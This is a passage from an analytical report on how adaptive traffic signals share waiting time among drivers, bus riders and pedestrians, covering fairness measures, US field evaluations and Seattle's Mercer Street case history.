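Some researchers have built signal controllers that minimise person delay directly. Christofa (2012), in *Traffic Signal Optimization with Transit Priority*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Alexander Skabardonis at Berkeley, set out one of the clearest versions. Once per cycle, the controller chooses the green times that minimise

Σ oₐ × dₐ + Σ o_b × (1 + δ_b) × d_b

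The first sum covers cars and the second covers buses, with o the number of people on board and d the delay. The term δ gives extra weight to late buses. It can grow with how far the bus is behind its timetable, or jump from 0 to 1 once the bus is, say, five minutes late, so that each person on board counts double. The cycle length and the order of phases stay fixed. Automatic counters on the buses would supply passenger numbers, while each car is assigned an average occupancy.

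Christofa tested the method with data from a busy junction in Athens that 43 buses crossed in the morning peak. The test assumed 40 people per bus, 1.25 per car and perfect information about arrivals. Minimising person delay instead of vehicle delay cut total person delay by 7.1%. Bus users' delay fell by 35.6% and car users' rose by 3.5%. The average bus saved 13 seconds and the average car lost 1.5. The gains shrank as traffic approached capacity, because the controller had less spare green time to reallocate. They were also much smaller at a Californian junction with a shorter cycle and four phases. There, raising the average bus load above 10 people made no significant difference, because the buses already had nearly all the priority the junction could give. A rough passenger count may therefore be good enough for this purpose.

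The thesis's stated aim is to minimise delay for "all travelers", meaning car and bus users. Pedestrians are considered only through the minimum green times that let them cross safely, so their waiting adds nothing to the total. At the invented junction, this objective gives 48,800 person-seconds for Plan A and 49,440 for Plan B, so A is chosen. If one of the ten buses is late and its passengers count double, B wins by 160. The 300 pedestrians would save 6,000 seconds in total under B, but that saving cannot change the decision.

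Counting occupants also changes the incentive to share a vehicle. *HumanLight* (2023), which trains a person-based controller by trial and error, explicitly aims to encourage ridesharing. It gives a car with four people in it more priority than a car with one, which a controller that only minimises vehicle delay cannot do.

### The weight hidden in a cap

A cap implies a weight, even if the engineer never sets one. Suppose the engineer can alternate between the two plans, running B for a share x of the time. Pedestrians then wait 50 − 20x seconds on average, and people in cars wait 20 + 6x. If the engineer minimises total person delay while capping pedestrians' average wait at 40 seconds, x is one half and the total is 45,120 person-seconds per hour.

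Relaxing the cap to 41 seconds lets x fall to 0.45 and the total to 44,988, a saving of 132. Economists call this saving the shadow price of the cap, which is how much the objective would improve if the limit were one unit looser. The looser cap makes 300 pedestrians each wait one second longer, so the net saving is 132 / 300 = 0.44 seconds for each second of extra pedestrian waiting. People in cars therefore gain 1.44 seconds for each second that pedestrians lose. By holding the cap at 40, the engineer treats pedestrian waiting as worth 1.44 times as much as waiting in a car.

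The implied weight changes with the cap. If a Plan C cut pedestrians' wait to 20 seconds and raised car occupants' to 34, going from B to C would add 11,520 seconds of delay for people in cars and save pedestrians 3,000, so a cap between 20 and 30 seconds implies a weight of 3.84. The implied weight also changes with the time of day. With 30 pedestrians an hour instead of 300 and the same traffic, the 40-second cap implies a weight of 14.4. With 600 cars instead of 1,200 and the same mean delays, Plan B already has the lower person delay, so the cap makes no difference and its shadow price is zero.

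Limits can be read this way in systems already in use. SCOOT's performance index leaves pedestrians out, so its timings can account for their waiting only through its limits and priority functions. An observer can also work backwards from a city's choice of plan. At the junction without buses, a city that knows both plans and runs A is acting as if the weight were at most 1.44.

### What fairness can cost in total

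Departing from the most efficient plan normally reduces the total benefit. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, in *The Price of Fairness*, an earlier paper prompted partly by disputes over sharing out air traffic delays, asked how large the loss can get. They defined the price of fairness as

(highest possible total benefit − total benefit under the fair rule) / highest possible total benefit

and proved that with n parties the price of max-min fairness is at most

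1 − 4n / (n + 1)²

That is 11.1% for two parties, 25% for three and 44.4% for five. They found a limit of 8.6% for proportional fairness with two parties, and *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) has since lowered it to 6.7%.

A small case reaches the 25% limit. Suppose two vehicle movements can run at the same time, a pedestrian phase stops both, and each party's benefit is its share of the green. Giving all the time to vehicles produces a total benefit of 1 + 1 = 2. Max-min gives every party half the time, for a total of 1.5, which is a quarter less because serving pedestrians means stopping both vehicle movements.

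These limits hold only if the set of possible outcomes is convex and every party has the same maximum possible benefit. Convex means that any blend of two achievable outcomes is also achievable, as when a signal alternates between plans. Analysts often rescale benefits to make the maximums equal, but *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* points out that this is not legitimate when the units have a meaning of their own, such as airline delays. The same objection applies to seconds of delay at a crossing.

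At the invented junction without buses, with v at 100 seconds, the best total benefit is 115,200 for people in cars and 21,000 for pedestrians. Because these figures are so unequal, the more general limit in *The Price of Fairness* rises to 47%. Choosing B actually reduces total benefit by 2.0%, or by 0.9% with v at 200, and increases total person delay by 6.0%, so the size of the sacrifice depends on how the analyst expresses it. The limit also depends on who counts as a party. If each of the 1,740 people is a separate party, the formula for equal benefits gives a limit of more than 99%, which rules out almost no loss.

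A fairer rule can lose almost no efficiency in practice, even when the theoretical limit on the loss is high. *Distributive Perimetral Queue Balancing Mechanisms* (2026) simulated signals that hold vehicles back at the edge of a congested zone. A max-min version of the control was as efficient as the ordinary one and cut the longest queues by about 7%. All the queues were of vehicles, so the study tested fairness only between drivers.

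### Is counting people equally neutral?

Total person delay is appealing because it counts everyone once, and no official has to decide that one kind of traveller matters more. A deeper argument comes from Harsanyi's work. Someone choosing a plan without knowing which of the 1,740 people they will be has an expected wait of 25.2 seconds under A and 26.7 under B, so they will choose A if that is all they care about.

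That last condition is a strong assumption, because someone who minds a 50-second wait more than twice as much as a 25-second one might well choose B. The α in alpha-fairness comes from this idea, and the economist Anthony Atkinson adapted it from measures of how much individuals dislike risk. Equal counting corresponds to α = 0, which assumes that 6 seconds lost by each of ten people exactly cancel a minute gained by one. That may be reasonable, but it is a view about how waiting adds up. Equal counting also treats a second on a wet kerb as equal to a second in a car seat, although people surveyed can value the two differently.

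The rule also depends on a decision about whom to count, and Christofa's objective shows that a person-based system can leave out everyone on foot. Even a complete count reflects past decisions. If long waits have discouraged people from walking through a junction, fewer pedestrians will be counted, and the sum will support keeping the waits long.

Counting each person's delay equally is still a good starting point, because anyone who wants a different weighting then has to justify it. It is also far closer to impartial than counting vehicle delay. But a city that adopts equal weights is still choosing one weighting among many.

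### Are caps cruder than weights?

The argument against caps is that they ignore how many people are waiting. A 40-second cap is the same for one pedestrian as for 300, and it allows a 39-second wait but not a 41-second one. In *A Max Pressure Algorithm for Traffic Signals Considering Pedestrian Queues*, Liu, Gayah and Levin (2024) simulated a grid of 25 junctions to compare a controller that had a threshold for the longest pedestrian wait with one that put a weight λ on the pedestrian queue.

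The researchers picked the threshold and the weight that gave the lowest person delay, assuming 1.3 people per vehicle. The weighted controller produced less person delay at all four traffic levels, by 114 person-hours at the lightest and 20 at the heaviest. However, a threshold above 60 seconds kept queues stable at the heaviest traffic level by making pedestrians wait longer. None of the tested weights could keep queues stable at that level.

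The result is evidence against using a cap alone. Until someone's wait exceeded the cap, the controller with the cap ran only phases in which no pedestrian could cross, even alongside parallel traffic. Pedestrian waiting therefore had zero weight below the cap, and average delay rose almost in proportion to the cap. A controller could instead give pedestrians some weight at all times and keep the cap for exceptional waits.

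A weight means little without the formula it belongs to. The pedestrian weight λ ranged from 0.0005 to 0.1 in the test, but it was applied to a term that was already far larger than the one for cars. This is because the formula multiplies each queue by the rate at which it can clear, and a crowd clears a crossing much faster than cars clear a lane. Liu and colleagues left individual traffic engineers to choose both λ and the threshold.

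Weights also do little for a lone pedestrian. If only one an hour used the invented junction, Plan B would need a weight of 432 to win. In theory, these controllers keep queues from growing indefinitely if any control strategy could serve the demand. But, as *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* explains, the standard proof assumes that queues take up no road space, and a bounded queue can still contain someone who has waited a very long time.

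A cap can also lead to a compromise that no weight would produce. Suppose Plan M gives people in cars 24 seconds and pedestrians 40, and the signal has to run a single plan all day. M beats A only if the weight on pedestrian waiting is above 1.92, and it beats B only if the weight is below 0.96, so no weight selects M. Minimising vehicle delay under a 40-second cap does select it. In an extreme example from Bertsimas and colleagues, the only options are to give everything to one of two people or to split it so wastefully that both get almost nothing. Max-min then picks the split, and the price of fairness approaches 100%. But where options can be blended, their proof implies that there is a set of weights for which the fair outcome also has the highest weighted total.

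A weight that rises with the length of the wait lies between the two approaches. *A pedestrian hopping model and traffic light scheduling for pedestrian-vehicle mixed-flow networks* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2017) replaced pedestrian delay with "unhappiness", which grows exponentially with the wait, so that larger groups would not always take priority over a few people who had waited a long time. If unhappiness were e^(d/30), where d is the delay in seconds, one person who had waited 120 seconds would count for 55 and ten people who had each waited 20 seconds would count for 19 in total, so the one person would go first. If the delays were simply added, the totals would be 120 and 200 seconds, and the ten would go first.

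### What the mathematics leaves open

Economists have tried to derive the right rule from principles that any fair division should satisfy, but two of these principles conflict. Under the first, removing an option nobody chose should not change the outcome. Under the second, a party should not end up worse off when new options let it do at least as well as before at every level of the other party's benefit. For example, if a better detector allowed faster service for pedestrians without delaying drivers, pedestrians should not wait longer afterwards. Together with three milder conditions, the first principle leads to proportional fairness and the second leads to max-min fairness when there are two parties. No rule satisfies all five. Bertsimas and colleagues accept that no principle of fairness has universal agreement.

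The formulas also do not specify the span over which to compare people's waits. Someone who walks through five junctions like this one waits 250 seconds under Plan A and 150 under Plan B, but a rule applied to each junction separately does not account for these totals. Many people also drive on some days and walk on others, so a comparison over a year would show smaller differences between people than a comparison over an hour.

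All of these calculations take the plans' effects as given, but only measurements on the street can establish them. If Plan B delayed people in cars by an extra 3 seconds instead of 6, the break-even weight without buses would be 0.72, and B would have the lower person delay with everyone counted equally.

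## Field evaluations: what before-and-after and on-off tests measured

Most evaluators of adaptive signals time vehicles along a main road under the old timings and again under the new system. Some also measure queues or delays on the side streets. Five evaluations of American systems, published between 2010 and 2021, cover 13 corridors. Drivers on the main road often saved time, while drivers on the side streets often lost some. Operators later abandoned the adaptive system on four of the corridors.

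### How the tests work

In a before-and-after study, researchers measure traffic before and after the operator installs the new system. *Before and After-Implementation Studies of Advanced Signal Control Technologies in Florida* (Elefteriadou, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2019) covers eight main roads that used either InSync or another adaptive system, SynchroGreen. *Evaluation of an Adaptive Traffic Signal System* (Hutton, Bokenkroger and Meyer, 2010) covers 2.5 miles of Route 291 in Lee's Summit, Missouri, where the state put InSync on 12 signals in March 2009. The researchers took measurements in November 2008 and about one month and five months after the installation. Each time, they drove the road about 12 times per direction in each of five parts of the day, trying to overtake as many cars as overtook them so that their journey time would be typical.

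Traffic can change between the before and after measurements for reasons unrelated to the signals. In Lee's Summit, total traffic before and after differed by less than 4%, so a drop in demand is unlikely to explain the results. On one Florida corridor, Panama City Beach Parkway, tourist traffic was growing, and the researchers thought this growth might have hidden a safety benefit.

Regression to the mean is harder to rule out. Engineers often choose a road for treatment when its delays are unusually bad, and such delays tend to ease anyway. Suppose a drive averages 6 minutes but varies between 5 and 7 from month to month. If researchers measure it first in a 7-minute month and again in a 6-minute one, they will record a 14% drop even if nobody has touched the signals. The Florida study found larger improvements where traffic had been slower, and Hutton and colleagues found them at the times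 of day with the most delay. Regression to the mean would produce some of that pattern by itself.

Chance variation between drives cannot explain the largest changes in Lee's Summit. Late-morning southbound drives averaged 370 seconds before the adaptive signals were installed and 226 seconds afterwards. The fastest of the 12 earlier drives took 301 seconds, and the slowest of the 24 later ones took 302.

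An on-off test avoids some of these problems by comparing periods close together on a road that already has the system. *Evaluation of Arterial Corridor Improvements and Traffic Management Plans in Florida* (Elefteriadou, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2019) tested InSync on a 4.1-mile corridor with 14 signals in Jacksonville. It compared two days with the system on in March 2019 with two days with it off in April. Travel time with the system on was 21.2% lower southbound and 4.4% lower northbound. But two days of each is a small sample, and a single switch cannot separate the system's effect from other differences between March and April.

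In a longer test, Mesa, Arizona, turned off an adaptive system that had been running for over a year and used ordinary coordinated plans for about 30 days. Gettman, Fok and colleagues (2013) describe the test in *Measures of Effectiveness and Validation Guidance for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies*, the Federal Highway Administration's guidance on checking whether adaptive systems work. The researchers combined test drives with Bluetooth travel times, traffic counts and detailed signal records. They attributed the uncertainty about adaptive control's benefits partly to wide variation in how evaluators report performance. The guidance lists "access equity" as a possible objective, alongside smooth flow and throughput, so an operator could test whether a system shares green time acceptably as well as whether it speeds up the main road.

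### What main roads gain and side streets lose

On Florida's eight corridors, average travel time fell by 9.36%. At the two junctions on each corridor that the researchers considered critical, queues on the main road fell by 15.57% and queues on the side streets grew by 16.98%. The main road carried 6.96% more traffic through these junctions, and the side streets carried 0.69% more.

These figures imply a change in waiting time, because the average wait is the average queue divided by the flow. If the percentages hold for average queues, each driver on a side street waited about 16% longer and each driver on the main road about 21% less. Whether total waiting fell depends on how long the queues were originally. It fell if the side-street queues were originally less than about 92% as long as the main-road queues, which is plausible where the side streets are quiet.

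Hutton and colleagues measured side-street delay in Lee's Summit directly, on eight approaches at four junctions. Most changes ranged from 3 seconds less per vehicle to 12 seconds more. Delay generally increased most where and when the main road benefited most. At Langsford Road in the evening peak, delay on the main road fell from 51 seconds to 6 for southbound drivers and from 24 to 5 for northbound drivers. On the side street, it rose from 23 seconds to 41 for westbound drivers and by about 2 seconds for eastbound drivers. Because the main road also carried more traffic than the side street, total vehicle delay at this junction almost certainly fell.

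That is a good result if vehicle delay is the objective. Hutton and colleagues still left the state's engineers to decide how to divide delay between the roads, and expected the decision to depend partly on what local drivers would accept. Technicians reported more complaints about the signals after the installation, including skipped phases and greens too short to clear the queue.

Counting errors can also affect who gets green time. When the researchers checked InSync's cameras against a 12-hour manual count at one junction, the two agreed within 2% for through traffic on the main road, but the cameras overcounted vehicles making some turns by up to 94%. Overcounting would tend to give those drivers more green time than they needed.

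### The waits that corridor travel time leaves out

Corridor travel time is the time a vehicle takes to drive from one end of the main road to the other. It leaves out drivers who cross the road and only partly covers those who join or leave it partway along. It can even leave out waiting on the main road itself.

The southbound test drives in Lee's Summit started in the middle of the northernmost junction, at Mulberry Street, so their travel times excluded any wait at that signal. Hutton and colleagues measured this wait separately and found that it grew from 10 to 27 seconds in the evening peak. They suggested that the signal was holding vehicles back and releasing them in groups that could travel smoothly along the rest of the road. Southbound travel time in the evening peak fell by 74 seconds, but adding the extra 17 seconds at Mulberry Street reduces the saving to 57 seconds.

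Something similar may have happened in Jacksonville. Southbound queues grew at Wonderwood Drive, at the northern end of the corridor, and the researchers thought InSync might be holding vehicles there by design. Drivers met little delay after that junction. Holding vehicles at the entrance can be a sensible way to run a road, but to evaluate it fairly, researchers have to start timing drivers before they join the queue.

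### Corridors where both streets got slower

In Champaign, Illinois, most of the changes under adaptive control were for the worse, on both the main road and the side streets. The state installed the SynchroGreen adaptive system at six junctions on Neil Street in 2015. *Evaluation of Adaptive Signal Control Technology* (Benekohal, Garshasebi and colleagues, 2019) used video from five of them to compare ordinary coordinated plans in February and March 2017 with adaptive control in April. It made 57 comparisons, each covering one approach at one time of day.

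Stopped delay, the time vehicles spend stationary, rose significantly in 23 comparisons (40%), did not change significantly in 32 (56%) and fell in 2 (4%). It rose in 13 of the 30 comparisons on Neil Street and 10 of the 27 on side streets. The abstract's figure of 56% for the share that rose appears to be a mistake, because the individual results add up to 23 increases.

During the noon peak at Kirby Avenue, for example, northbound drivers on Neil Street stopped for an average of 14 seconds instead of 20, one of the two improvements. On Kirby Avenue, the average rose from 25 to 62 seconds eastbound and from 15 to 32 westbound. At the recorded traffic volumes, northbound drivers saved about 65 vehicle-seconds per cycle, while drivers on Kirby Avenue lost more than five times as much.

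The researchers also combined volume, delay and queues into a single rating for each approach, and found that performance had deteriorated in 35 of 56 cases. This slightly overstates the harm, because in 7 of the 35 neither delay nor queues had grown significantly. Those cases were rated worse because delay and queues had stayed the same while traffic fell.

The statistical tests also treat the 30 or so signal cycles in an hour of video as separate observations, but that hour usually came from a single day, so the tests cannot rule out an unusual day. At the threshold the researchers used, about 2 of the 57 results would be expected to be significant by chance. They found 25, nearly all in the same direction and spread over several dates, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

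The project's final report, *Evaluation of Adaptive Signal Control Technology* (Benekohal, Jeon and colleagues, 2019), also reports travel times for the whole corridor. In the direction with the most traffic, trips took 45.0 seconds longer in the morning peak (northbound) and 51.8 seconds longer in the evening peak (southbound). In the evening peak, Kirby Avenue got too little green time to clear its queue in 40% to 62% of cycles, while some of Neil Street's green time went unused. The state shut the system down in May 2017, mainly because it was unsure about maintenance and what would happen if the system failed.

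An earlier evaluation in Champaign was much more favourable. It compared 2015 with 2013 and found improvements in 41% of cases and deterioration in 29%. The 2017 comparison is more trustworthy because its measurements were only weeks apart, rather than two years. But the vendor had adjusted the system between the two evaluations, so the system's performance may really have worsened.

In Omaha, Nebraska, adaptive control also slowed traffic in most periods. *Evaluating ASCT Operations for Dodge Street Corridor* (Sharma, Poddar and colleagues, 2021) covers 31 signals on two roads, Dodge Street and 84th Street. After a disappointing start in 2019, the supplier adjusted the settings. The city then turned the system off for the first week of February 2020 and back on the following week. In test drives along Dodge Street, average travel time rose from 300 seconds with the system off to 334 with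 it on eastbound, and from 335 to 372 westbound. Between 5 and 6 pm, Bluetooth sensors recorded a much bigger westbound increase, from 5.1 minutes to 8.5.

On 84th Street, travel time rose in most periods, although it fell 15% for southbound drivers in the evening peak. Side-street delay on both roads also rose at most times of day. The evening peak on Dodge Street was an exception, because adaptive control ran shorter cycles then than the old plan did. At other times its cycles were mostly longer.

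The city responded by switching off adaptive control on Dodge Street in the evening peak, the only period when cycles had become shorter. Shorter cycles tend to help side-street drivers and pedestrians. Switching it off may still have reduced total delay, since Dodge Street carries more traffic than any other corridor in Omaha and its drivers were losing minutes. The published results give no total for both streets together, so they don't show whether it did.

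### How good were the old timings?

Much of the difference between these studies probably comes from the timings that adaptive control replaced. In Lee's Summit, the old morning plan favoured northbound traffic. InSync saved southbound drivers 110 seconds in the morning peak but brought northbound drivers no significant gain. In Jacksonville, the direction that improved by only 4.4% already had well-adjusted signals. Benekohal and colleagues described Champaign's old plan as close to the best such a system could achieve. Sharma and colleagues concluded that adaptive control in Omaha did worse than a well-timed corridor.

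An evaluation can therefore credit adaptive control with gains that ordinary retiming would also have produced. Staff in Lee's Summit had retimed the corridor fairly often and thought there was little left to gain, but the evaluation did not test whether they were right. Hutton and colleagues recommended first trying cheaper solutions such as retiming.

Two older studies that they summarise come closer to a fair comparison. In Park City, Utah, engineers had fine-tuned both SCATS and the fixed plans before researchers switched between them. SCATS reduced travel time by about 2% at weekend midday peaks, 4% in the weekday evening peak and just over 7% in the morning peak. In Gresham, Oregon, repeated measurements over ten years showed that fixed plans performed worse as traffic changed. SCATS then beat a three-year-old plan at every time of day except in the busier direction of the morning peak,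 which that plan favoured. The main advantage of adaptive control may be that its timings go out of date more slowly, which a test lasting a few weeks cannot detect.

Omaha provided some evidence for this when the pandemic lockdown began in March 2020. Traffic fell sharply, and the system shortened its cycles without anyone writing a new plan. City staff also said they seldom had to intervene when lane closures or incidents changed the traffic.

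The Florida study found smaller gains on corridors with more traffic and more closely spaced junctions. Newberry Road in Gainesville had 8.3 signals per mile, nearly twice as many as any other corridor in the study. Adaptive control made traffic worse there, and the operator removed it.

### What a benefit-cost ratio can include

The Florida study put the benefits of adaptive control at 12.8 times its costs, or 5.4 times excluding safety benefits. The non-safety benefits came mainly from shorter travel times along the corridors. More than half of the higher figure comes from fewer or less serious crashes, but the researchers warned that a single death could turn the safety result from positive to negative, so the lower figure is more reliable.

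A ratio of 5.4 means $5.40 in benefits for every dollar spent. If people whose delay nobody recorded lost time worth $1.40 per dollar spent, the ratio would fall to 4. Their losses would have to reach $4.40 per dollar before the project stopped being worthwhile, so a high ratio leaves some margin for unrecorded losses. But nobody can tell how large those losses are without measuring the delay, and the ratio doesn't show whether it is fair for those people to bear them.

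Hutton and colleagues did not calculate a ratio for Lee's Summit, although they judged the system a good investment. They advised including turning vehicles and drivers from the side streets in a full calculation, because their extra delay and fuel use would cancel some of the main road's benefits. They did not mention pedestrians in this advice.

### Whose delay the researchers recorded

| Place | Drivers on the main road | Drivers on side streets | People on foot |
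|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, eight corridors | Travel time down 9.36%; queues down 15.57% | Queues up 16.98% | Not among the five main measures |
| Lee's Summit | Travel time down by 0 to 39% | Mostly between 3 seconds less and 12 more | Not measured |
| Jacksonville | Travel time down 21.2% and 4.4% | Queues counted at two junctions | Not among the five main measures |
| Champaign | Peak travel time up 45 and 52 seconds in the busier directions | Stopped delay up in 10 of 27 comparisons | Considered as a possible cause of vehicle delay |
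| Omaha, Dodge Street | Travel time up about 11% | Delay up at most times of day | Cycle length, which affects their wait |

The two Florida projects used the same five measures: travel time, delay at junctions, queue length, the share of the available lane that the queue filled, and traffic flow. All five concern vehicles. The researchers expressed flow in passenger car equivalents, which count a large vehicle as several cars because it takes up more of the road's capacity. A bus would therefore count for more than a car, but the number of passengers on it would make no difference.

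In Lee's Summit, the installed version of InSync could not include pedestrians in its calculations. When someone pressed the crossing button, the signal overrode the system and interrupted the main road's green wave. Hutton and colleagues did not measure how many people crossed, so they said the buttons' effect on the system's performance was unknown. With this design, main-road travel times would be shortest on days when few people wanted to cross.

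The Champaign researchers looked at pedestrians at Stadium Drive only as a possible reason for vehicles' poorer performance. Pedestrians' own waits can be roughly estimated from the cycle length, which was 110 or 120 seconds when the researchers filmed. If every cycle had a 10-second Walk, people arriving at random would wait 45 to 50 seconds on average. Drivers on nearly every approach had less stopped delay than that, under both the old plan and the new system. This estimate can't replace a measurement, because the Walk intervals may have been longer or have appeared only on request.

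The same reasoning applies to Omaha, where Sharma and colleagues recorded cycle lengths on both roads. An evaluator who already has the signal records could estimate pedestrians' average wait at every crossing with almost no extra work.

A test car's travel time is a poor guide to a bus's, because the bus stops for passengers and may miss the green wave that the car catches. In Omaha, a bus rapid transit line was about to open on the corridor when the Nebraska Department of Transportation published a short brief on the project. *Evaluating ASCT Operations for Dodge Street Corridor* (2021) listed the signals' performance with the new buses as a subject for further study. Portland, Oregon, has done such a study.

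### What operators publish

By 2025, Nebraska's two largest cities, Omaha and Lincoln, had abandoned adaptive control and returned to traditional methods. In an update to its brief that year, the Nebraska Department of Transportation said that neither system had delivered the expected traffic benefits and that it did not plan to use adaptive control in its own projects. Its published results measured travel time on the main road and delay on the side streets, so its reasons for abandoning the technology centred on vehicles, as did other operators' reasons for buying it.

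Suppliers of newer systems also tend to publish vehicle measures. Google's Green Light uses driving patterns from Google Maps to suggest changes to existing signal plans, which a city's engineers can accept or reject. In October 2023, Google gave early estimates of up to 30% fewer stops and up to 10% lower emissions at junctions. Both figures describe vehicles, and both are best results rather than typical ones. Tees Valley's 2025 announcement about FUSION gave a single figure for average delay at one junction. To find out whether such software shares waiting time differently, a city would need separate figures for drivers, bus passengers, cyclists and pedestrians, measured with the system on and off.

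## A case history: Seattle's Mercer Street, 2017 to 2025

Seattle judged its first adaptive signals, on Mercer Street, by vehicle measures much like those in the evaluations above. Pedestrians then complained about waits the city had not measured, and the city changed some of the settings. Over the next few years, it also changed its default for pedestrian signals.

Mercer is a six-lane street just north of the city centre. It links the I-5 motorway to South Lake Union, where Amazon has its headquarters, and to Uptown, which has a large arena. *What Does I-5 Ramp Metering Mean for SDOT's Mercer Corridor?* (Packer, 2018) reported that daily traffic near the motorway rose from 37,900 vehicles in 2010 to 66,100 in 2016. Drivers mostly travel east or west along Mercer, while buses and many pedestrians cross it from north to south.

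### The launch and the official results

The Seattle Department of Transportation (SDOT) switched on SCOOT in late March 2017. SDOT's launch announcement, *City of Seattle introduces Mercer Adaptive Signal System To Keep Traffic Moving*, listed 32 junctions on Mercer and nearby streets, with equipment to detect vehicles in every lane. SDOT operations director Mark Bandy told the local television station KIRO 7 that the goal was more reliable east-west travel times. SDOT also shortened Walk intervals and, at many crossings, showed Walk only when someone pressed the button.

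After a month, SDOT reported that eastbound drivers were saving an average of 2.7 minutes in the evening peak and that their travel times were 38% more reliable, according to Roads & Bridges' *Seattle deploys adaptive traffic-control system along congested corridor*. Eastbound drivers saved 18 seconds in the morning, while westbound trips became slightly slower. Seattle Transit Blog's *mercer corridor project shows there are no silver bullets* (2017) calculated that the evening saving would shorten a one-mile trip from 12 minutes to 9.3.

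SCOOT's supplier, Siemens, published a larger figure that summer. *Deploying SCOOT in Seattle* (2017) reported an eastbound evening saving of 6.2 minutes at the end of July. The baseline was 16 weekdays in March, so seasonal differences in traffic may account for some of the gain. Siemens also estimated that commuters saved 36.4 hours a year, but its own peak figures of 6.2 minutes on the way home and 0.7 on the way in would come to only about 29 hours over 250 working days.

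By June 2019 the city put the eastbound evening saving at 8.6 minutes. But the state had begun metering traffic onto I-5 in spring 2018, and the number of vehicles in the evening peak had fallen from nearly 9,000 soon after the launch to 7,673 in January 2018. The 8.6-minute saving therefore reflects more than SCOOT's effect.

### What people on foot reported

SDOT's published results covered vehicle speed, travel time, reliability and volume, along with estimates of fuel use and emissions. They did not include pedestrian waiting times, so the evidence about pedestrians in 2017 comes mainly from residents and campaigners.

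*Adaptive Signal System Kicks Pedestrians To The Curb* (Ostrow, 2017) reported waits of more than three minutes to cross and Walk signals that failed to appear for two or more cycles. At one crossing, campaigners recorded 11 seconds for people walking and 55 for cars. A reader of Seattle Transit Blog needed about seven minutes to make the two crossings to the diagonally opposite corner at Mercer and Terry Avenue. Another reader, who had crossed Mercer several times in the previous three months, found the waits long but not unusual for a six-lane street.

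These are individual observations, probably from some of the worst moments, and they don't give an average. But the long waits are plausible. In a 120-second cycle with a 7-second Walk, someone who just misses the Walk waits nearly four minutes if the signal skips the next one.

On 30 May 2017, neighbourhood groups led 35 people, including SDOT's director and the city traffic engineer, on a walk along the corridor. Ostrow wrote that the signal at 1st Avenue North skipped several cycles while the group waited to cross Mercer. SDOT then said it was willing to lengthen Walk intervals where parallel traffic had a green light, stop the signals from skipping Walks, and include pedestrian delay in future evaluations. It did not clearly agree to show Walk without a button press.

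### The department's defence

SDOT had already answered its critics in a blog post, *Adapting to Mercer Street*. It argued that showing Walk in every cycle, even with nobody waiting, would slow everyone else, including pedestrians crossing on adjacent streets. SDOT had detectors for vehicles, buses and bicycles, but could detect waiting pedestrians only if they pressed the button. It was looking at technology that might make the buttons unnecessary.

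SDOT acknowledged that it had shortened the Walk interval to improve overall traffic flow. Anyone who pressed the button still got the minimum time needed to cross, based on a federal walking speed, and staff were reviewing the timings. SDOT added that people might have less time to cross Mercer but had more opportunities to do so, which would help around Valley Street, where many people walk to and from South Lake Union.

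The argument about adjacent streets is sound where few people cross. A Walk signal across six lanes takes green time from Mercer or lengthens the cycle. Neighbouring junctions share a cycle length, so a longer cycle may also make people wait longer at other crossings. The argument is weaker at a busy crossing, where somebody presses the button in most cycles anyway.

More frequent chances to cross could also have made up for a shorter Walk. Suppose the old signals showed a 20-second Walk every 150 seconds, and SCOOT showed a 7-second Walk every 100 seconds. The mean wait for people arriving at random would fall from 56 seconds to 43. But if SCOOT skipped every second Walk, the mean wait would rise to 93 seconds. SDOT gave no figures for how often Walk appeared, so its claim remained untested.

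The defence did not explain why Walk intervals were also so short for people crossing the side streets. These people walk parallel to Mercer's traffic, which had a long green whether or not anyone was crossing.

### The July 2017 changes

SDOT lengthened those Walk intervals at six junctions in July. According to SDOT's *More Time to Walk along Mercer*, the interval rose from 7 seconds to 15 at Fairview, Westlake and Dexter avenues, and from 7 to 40 at Terry, 6th and Taylor avenues. Staff based the new values on how much green time SCOOT was already giving traffic. After two weeks, SDOT had found no negative effect on travel times along Mercer.

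If the cycle lasted 120 seconds and Walk appeared in every cycle, pedestrians would wait an average of 53 seconds with a 7-second Walk, 46 with a 15-second Walk and 27 with a 40-second Walk. At three of the junctions, pedestrians could therefore have been waiting about twice as long as necessary, with no benefit to drivers on Mercer.

SDOT's finding is only a brief statement about two weeks, and it does not cover drivers turning across the crossings, who may have waited longer for pedestrians. But the extra Walk time probably did not slow Mercer's through traffic, because it fitted within the green time that traffic already had.

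SDOT also adjusted two junctions in Uptown, which let it shorten the signal cycle throughout that area by 12 seconds. This would reduce pedestrians' average wait by about 6 seconds and also help drivers waiting at red lights.

The longer Walk intervals did not help people crossing Mercer itself, where pedestrians and traffic did conflict. In November 2017 SDOT changed the time allowed for crossing Mercer, and Packer reported that the Walk signal then appeared less often. Ostrow (2018) wrote in *Eleven Ways Adaptive Signals Frustrate, Discourage, and Endanger People Who Walk* that signals still sometimes skipped the Walk after someone pressed the button, and that SDOT still did not measure pedestrian delay.

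### Counting people instead of vehicles

Critics also objected to what the system measured. Packer argued that it counted the vehicles that got through but not the pedestrians or bus passengers, so it could give those people priority only in crude ways.

The objection mattered beyond Mercer because SDOT planned to put SCOOT on Denny Way, a few blocks to the south. In November 2018 the City Council barred SDOT from going ahead with more adaptive systems until it presented a plan to better detect people walking, cycling and riding buses. *Transportation Budget Sails Through City Council with Only Minor Tweaks* (Packer, 2018) described this as a win for Move All Seattle Sustainably, a coalition of campaign groups. The Urbanist, which published Packer's and Ostrow's articles, was a founding member of the coalition, so it was a party to the dispute.

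A year later SDOT was going ahead with a $9.8 million project on Denny. *The $10 Million Plan for Adaptive Signals on Denny Way* (Packer, 2019) reported that people walking along Denny would not need to press a button, while people crossing it would need to at some junctions, but not at major ones such as Westlake Avenue. There, Packer wrote, pedestrians got about ten seconds of Walk and then waited 70 more for the next one, and dozens often gathered at the kerb in the rush hour. The planned system for detecting such crowds was not ready. SDOT said it was learning from the complaints about Mercer, where campaigners had by then noticed some improvement.

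### The 2021 signal policy

In spring 2020 SDOT began reprogramming many more signals to show Walk automatically. By July nearly 450 did so, including about 80% of signals in the densest areas, according to SDOT (2020). In January 2021, *SDOT Policy for Traffic Signal Cycle Time, and Pedestrian Signal Timing* (Emery, Chang and Rasmussen, 2021) formally made pedestrian recall the rule in all of the city's "urban centers" and "urban villages", which contain about 65% of its signals.

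The same policy set a maximum cycle length for each type of street. The last column below shows the average pedestrian wait at that length if every cycle has a 10-second Walk.

| Type of street | Target cycle (seconds) | Maximum cycle (seconds) | Mean wait on foot at the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
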